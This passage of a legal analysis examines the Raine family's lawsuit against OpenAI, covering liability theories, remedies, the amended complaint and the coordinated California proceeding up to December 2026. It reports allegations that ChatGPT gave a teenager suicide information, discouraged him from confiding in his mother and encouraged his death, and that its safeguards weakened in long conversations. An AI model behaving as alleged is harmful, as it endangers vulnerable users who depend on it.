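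ChatGPT adapts to its users even more, since it writes a new reply each time. The Raines can answer that OpenAI released one model to the general public, and that people who use it for very different purposes, such as a grandmother and a teenager, still share a minimum expectation of safety, which includes not helping a child plan his death.

Judge Kuhl's ruling could also hurt the Raines' negligence claims. She dismissed four product claims with almost the same titles as the Raines' first four, including the two for negligence, because the plaintiffs had based them all on product liability. A separate claim for ordinary negligence survived, but the August 2025 complaint has no such claim. A San Francisco judge need not follow a Los Angeles trial court, and one who did could still let the Raines reword their claims. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts that in March 2026 a jury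 found Meta and YouTube negligent in K.G.M.'s social media case, even without strict liability.

In *Garcia*, Judge Conway held instead that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Goldman calls this distinction nonsensical, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. He overstates the problem for some features, since a court can assess an age check without reading any chats. But his criticism applies strongly to the Raines' most serious allegations, which concern what ChatGPT told Adam. The Raines could use Judge Conway's reasoning for the missing cut-off and parental controls, but would have more trouble using it for the chatbot's encouragement. Her ruling applied Florida law and does not bind California courts, and no appeals court reviewed it because the parties settled.

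### Suicide as a cause, and the terms of use

An older California doctrine could strengthen OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), an appeals court held that a merely negligent defendant is not liable for a suicide if the victim understood the act and could have controlled the impulse, because the suicide is then an independent cause. The defendant can still be liable if the negligence produced an impulse the victim could not control.

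The Raines would answer that ChatGPT did more than leave Adam distressed. They allege that it gave him information, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and encouraged him to kill himself, so his suicide was the risk that made the design dangerous. They need only show that the design was a substantial factor in his death, even if there were other causes. A jury would still have to judge what Adam would have done without ChatGPT, given his earlier suicidal thoughts and the other sources of information available to him.

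OpenAI also argues that Adam misused ChatGPT. Its filing, quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*, cites policies that users must follow, which prohibit using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm". This looks weak as a complete defence, because California's standard jury instruction on consumer expectations covers products "used or misused" in a reasonably foreseeable way, and OpenAI's rule against using ChatGPT for suicide shows that it foresaw such use. The argument may help OpenAI more on damages, because a California jury can reduce an award for the injured person's share of the fault, even under strict liability.

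### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act protects online services from claims that treat them as the publisher of someone else's content. OpenAI reportedly invoked it in its November 2025 answer to the Raines, but OpenAI's own model wrote the replies. The law firm Houston Harbaugh's *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters* gives the likely response, that such a system works like a search engine and draws its text from existing material. But a search engine shows pages that others wrote, and nobody else had written the messages ChatGPT sent to Adam. Social media companies have a better claim to this protection, yet the Los Angeles Superior Court still rejected it in K.G.M.'s case because there was evidence that features such as endless scrolling had themselves harmed her.

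The free-speech objection is more serious. Character Technologies raised it in *Garcia*, arguing that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. Judge Conway allowed the company to assert that right but was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage of the case. Goldman thinks this is plainly wrong because stringing words together is speech. The free-speech group FIRE agrees that the output is expressive, and says the expression comes from the choices of the developers who train a model and the users who prompt it. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) calls the result "collaborative".

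A chatbot's replies are probably speech, but speech can still lead to liability. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* cites law professor Mary Anne Franks, who points out that some states make it a crime to tell someone to end their life. In 1975 the California Supreme Court held a radio station liable for a traffic death after its contest sent listeners racing to win a prize.

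The precedent closest to the Raines' facts favored the defendant. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a family blamed a song's lyrics for a suicide, and a California appeals court rejected the claim because they could not show that the music was "directed and intended" to bring about listeners' imminent suicide. CBS had released the same recording to everybody and knew nothing about the listener, whereas ChatGPT wrote its replies for Adam alone, after he had described his plans, so they were directed at him. The Raines would still have to show that someone intended the result, which is the same problem they face with "deliberately" in the Penal Code. They can avoid it here only if a court treats their case as one about design or declines to apply *McCollum* to a private conversation.

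## The relief sought and the fate of the claims up to December 2026

The Raines ask the court for money and for changes to ChatGPT. *Raine v. OpenAI, Complaint* (2025) leaves the amounts "to be determined at trial".

### The money

Under the first four claims, for defects, missing warnings and negligence, the Raines seek what Adam could have sought himself: compensation for his financial losses and his suffering before he died, and punitive damages. They seek the same sums under the seventh claim, but could collect them only once. Under the sixth, for wrongful death, they seek compensation for their own losses as parents. Under the fifth, the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) claim, they seek only one sum, a refund of Adam's subscription. ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month and he paid from at least January 2025 until he died in April, so the refund would be roughly $80. On all the claims, they also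 seek legal costs, lawyers' fees and interest for the period before judgment.

Most of the value of Adam's own claims lies in his suffering, and his parents sued in time to recover for it under section 377.34(b) of the Code of Civil Procedure. That compensation also affects how large a punitive award could be. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, though it left room for exceptions when terrible conduct causes a small financial loss. A punitive award of several million dollars would be hard to defend on appeal if the only compensation were $80 in fees, but much easier if a jury valued Adam's months of distress at a million dollars.

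California's standard jury instructions bar jurors from awarding anything for grief on the parents' own wrongful death claim. Jurors can compensate them for the loss of Adam's companionship and of the money he might have given them as an adult, but it is hard to predict what a 16-year-old would have earned or shared. Most of any award on this claim would probably be for companionship, which jurors have no formula for valuing.

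The Raines want every defendant to be liable for the full amount. But Proposition 51, which California voters passed in 1986, generally limits each defendant's liability for non-economic losses, such as suffering and lost companionship, in proportion to its fault. If a jury assigned Altman a tenth of the fault, for example, he would generally owe a tenth of those losses.

### The eight orders

The Raines request all eight orders under the UCL claim. If they lost that claim but won every other, the court could award them money but would have no obvious basis for making OpenAI change ChatGPT. A judge would decide whether to grant the orders even if a jury decided the rest, because the California Supreme Court held in 2020 that there is no right to a jury trial on UCL claims.

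The table compares the orders with the closest changes OpenAI announced between August 2025 and February 2026.

| Order requested | Closest change by OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Mandatory age verification | Software that estimates whether a user is under 18 (January 2026) |
| Parental consent and parental controls for all minors | Optional parental controls (September 2025) |
| Automatic ending of conversations that discuss self-harm or suicide methods | No direct counterpart |
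| Reports to parents when minors express suicidal thoughts | Alerts to parents with linked accounts if reviewers see signs of acute distress (September 2025) |
| Fixed refusals on self-harm and suicide methods that users cannot get around | Further safety training, and a switch to slower reasoning models for some sensitive conversations (September 2025) |
| Clear, prominent warnings about psychological dependence | Reminders to take a break during long sessions (August 2025) |
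| No marketing to minors without safety disclosures | No direct counterpart |
| Quarterly compliance audits by an independent monitor | An advisory council on well-being, without auditing powers (October 2025) |

OpenAI announced the break reminders three weeks before the Raines sued. It promised parental controls in its blog post of 26 August 2025, the day they filed the complaint.

Unlike the requested order, the parental controls work only if the teenager agrees to link accounts with a parent. Linked parents can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or turn off its memory, but they cannot read the chats. In a case like Adam's, a teenager who is hiding his distress can decline the link. Mandatory parental consent would remove that choice, but I doubt it would have helped Adam much, because plenty of parents would approve a tool their son wanted for chemistry homework. The reports to parents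 address his situation more directly.

Training cannot guarantee refusals that users "cannot" get around, as the order would require. OpenAI could add a separate filter to block dangerous answers, but filters also miss some. To make the order enforceable, a judge would probably need to set a maximum failure rate on an agreed test that includes long conversations. The independent monitor could then check whether OpenAI's models exceeded that rate.

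In paragraph 175, the Raines also ask OpenAI to delete models and training data built from conversations with Adam and other minors that it obtained "without appropriate safeguards", and to keep auditable records of where its data comes from. The complaint's final list of requests omits both measures, but the Raines could still seek them under their general request for any other relief the court thinks just.

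Deleting a model is a drastic remedy, but it has a precedent. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over a diet app that had collected children's data without parental permission. The company agreed to destroy the data and any algorithms it had built with them. This remedy would be much harder to apply to OpenAI. A court would need to know which models had learned from which children's chats, and deleting a general-purpose model would affect millions of people who had done nothing wrong.

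OpenAI's later changes may weaken the case for the court orders the Raines seek. The Raines allege that the unlawful practices "continue to this day" and that GPT-4o is still available to minors, but OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Judges are generally reluctant to prohibit conduct that has stopped and is unlikely to resume. The Raines can answer that OpenAI could reverse a voluntary change at any time, and that it has made no change corresponding to some of the orders.

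The Raines could also use the changes at trial as evidence that a safer design was possible. California's Evidence Code bars plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove negligence, so that companies are not discouraged from making them. The state's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this bar does not apply to strict product liability. The dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product could therefore affect both what the Raines have to prove and what the jury hears about the parental controls.

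### Privacy and the age of users

A company has to check every user's age to find out which users are children. Adults who have asked ChatGPT about an illness or a failing marriage may not want to give OpenAI a passport or a face scan. Altman conceded in September 2025 that asking for identification compromises adults' privacy, though he thought the tradeoff worthwhile. The Raines could reply that an outside company can confirm that someone is over 18 without passing on a name. That helps with anonymity but still leaves a store of documents that someone could steal. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside supplier may have exposed identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted in disputes over their age.

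Most adults avoid this check because OpenAI estimates users' ages, and adults wrongly classified as minors can prove their age. The estimates rely on signals such as when people use their accounts, so OpenAI must monitor everyone to some extent, and the method will miss some teenagers.

The reports to parents could also put teenagers in more danger when their parents are the cause of their distress, for example through violence at home or hostility to a gay child. Other teenagers might stop telling the chatbot anything if they knew their parents would hear about it. This second objection is weaker in Adam's case. He told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts for months without his parents learning of them, so his openness did not get him their help. He also wrote that he wanted someone to find out and stop him.

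A compromise could draw on the law on minors' counselling that the Raines cite, which lets a professional leave the parents out when involving them would be inappropriate. The order they request has no such exception. Adding one would require a trained person to review each case before a report went out, which would cost OpenAI money and mean that strangers read some children's chats. OpenAI's alerts already involve human reviewers, so it evidently considers this feasible, at least for the most serious cases. I think an order with this exception would be easier to defend than the one in the complaint.

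### The amended complaint

On 22 October 2025 the Raines replaced their complaint with a longer one, *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*. It makes the same seven claims and requests the same eight orders, although a lettering mistake makes it look as if there are nine. The original complaint blamed contradictory safety rules on a rushed launch. The amended complaint keeps that allegation, and its main change is to add that OpenAI deliberately weakened its rules on suicide to keep people talking to ChatGPT.

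The Raines allege that OpenAI weakened its rules on suicide and self-harm in two steps. They say that guidelines from July 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of either subject, and that OpenAI dropped this requirement in May 2024, when it published the first Model Spec and told the model not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model only to take extra care.

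The Raines overstate the first step. The passage they reproduce from the 2022 guidelines defines self-harm content as material that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". That covers a request for such material, but it doesn't obviously cover a teenager who says he is lonely and has been thinking about death. The recommended reply, "I can't answer that", refuses a request without ending the conversation, yet the Raines call these refusals "hard stops". The passage also includes the instruction to "still take on a task", which sounds like it was meant for a person writing example answers.

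The second step is weaker still, because the February edition of the Model Spec still banned enabling self-harm, though in another section, as the Raines acknowledge in their amended complaint. They reply that OpenAI knew the rule was ineffective because the model's safeguards deteriorated in long conversations. If they can prove that, the exact wording of the Model Spec matters much less.

They also argue that the February edition directed ChatGPT to acknowledge the user's feelings, reassure him and keep him talking. They find this pattern in the chatbot's offer to help Adam write a note to his parents. But the same passage of the Model Spec tells the model to avoid "normalizing harmful behavior" and to offer crisis resources where appropriate. A reply that approved of Adam's plans broke those instructions. The exchange is better evidence that OpenAI failed to make the model follow its rules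 than that the rules caused the reply. The instruction never to quit the conversation is different because the chatbot followed it.

The Raines say Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and that messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. They attribute both increases to the February change. The timing fits, but Adam's condition was also getting worse over those months, and the rulebook's publication date doesn't show when OpenAI retrained the model. Records of each GPT-4o update would be much better evidence.

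The Raines added a more promising allegation about what OpenAI knew, which is that after May 2024 its internal reports showed a sharp rise in conversations involving mental health crises. They plead this only on information and belief, so they do not claim to have seen the reports. If the reports exist and date from before April 2025, they could support the warning claims and punitive damages far better than resignations by staff who worked on catastrophic risks.

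The Raines also treat OpenAI's blog post of 26 August 2025 as an admission. OpenAI wrote there that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, but did not say when. The Raines suggest that it found out either during the shortened testing or in the months afterwards, but they need to show that it knew before Adam's death.

The amended complaint uses words like "deliberate" and "intentional" more often, but it does not add a claim that OpenAI meant to harm Adam. For punitive damages, the Raines still plead "conscious disregard" for the safety of young users. They use "deliberate" to describe the decision to change the rules. That decision would be worse than carelessness if OpenAI understood the danger, but a company can deliberately tell a chatbot to keep talking to a distressed person because it believes that stopping would do more harm.

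### OpenAI's answer and the coordinated proceeding

OpenAI filed its answer, the denial that Bloomberg Law reported, on 25 November 2025. After filing an answer, a defendant in California can still argue that the claims fail in law by asking for judgment on the pleadings.

On 14 November, the plaintiffs in seven newer cases petitioned to have one judge manage their suits together with the Raines'. They argued that all eight cases concerned the same product and would face the same defences, and that separate judges might rule inconsistently. One of the firms behind the petition was the Tech Justice Law Project, which had helped file the Raines' original complaint, though the amended complaint lists only lawyers from Edelson PC.

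OpenAI supported the petition, but Matthew Raine and First County Bank, which had sued over a murder-suicide, opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition at a hearing on 30 January 2026, and San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) followed on 3 February. The order lists twelve cases, but Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted thirteen, probably including a case that Judge Murphy left out because he had not received proper notice of it.

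The order does not record why Raine objected, but delay is a likely reason. His family had sued more than two months before the petitioners and already had OpenAI's answer. Judge Murphy stayed every case until a permanent judge took over. The stay barred new motions about evidence and further challenges to the complaints, but the parties still had to negotiate in good faith over evidence they had already requested. He cancelled the hearing on OpenAI's separate request for a stay because his order had made it unnecessary.

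The coordinated cases remain separate, so the Raines keep their own claims and would receive their own damages. But they now share a judge and much of the preparation with dozens of other plaintiffs. This could help them, since every family wants the records of how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. A ruling on a common question, such as whether ChatGPT is a product, could also decide part of their case, even if another family's lawyers argued it.

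Judge Ethan Schulman now manages the proceeding. At a hearing on 24 July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers told him that the number of suits could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Microsoft is a defendant in the wider litigation, though the Raines did not name it in either version of their complaint. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported in August that Schulman had appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, one liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee. He warned them to avoid "undue disagreement or delay".

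On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states announced separate suits against OpenAI outside this proceeding, Bernard and Hendrix reported. If those states won orders protecting minors, OpenAI might have to make some of the changes the Raines want even before their case is over.

The proceeding still seems to be at an early stage. On 1 December 2026, KQED described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. The same day, Focal News called the question of whether ChatGPT is a product or a service central to the 33 coordinated suits, so Judge Schulman appears not to have settled it on a demurrer. There is no public sign of a trial date for the Raines. The coordinated social media cases in Los Angeles took about three years to reach their first verdict, and a similar pace would put the first verdict here in 2029.
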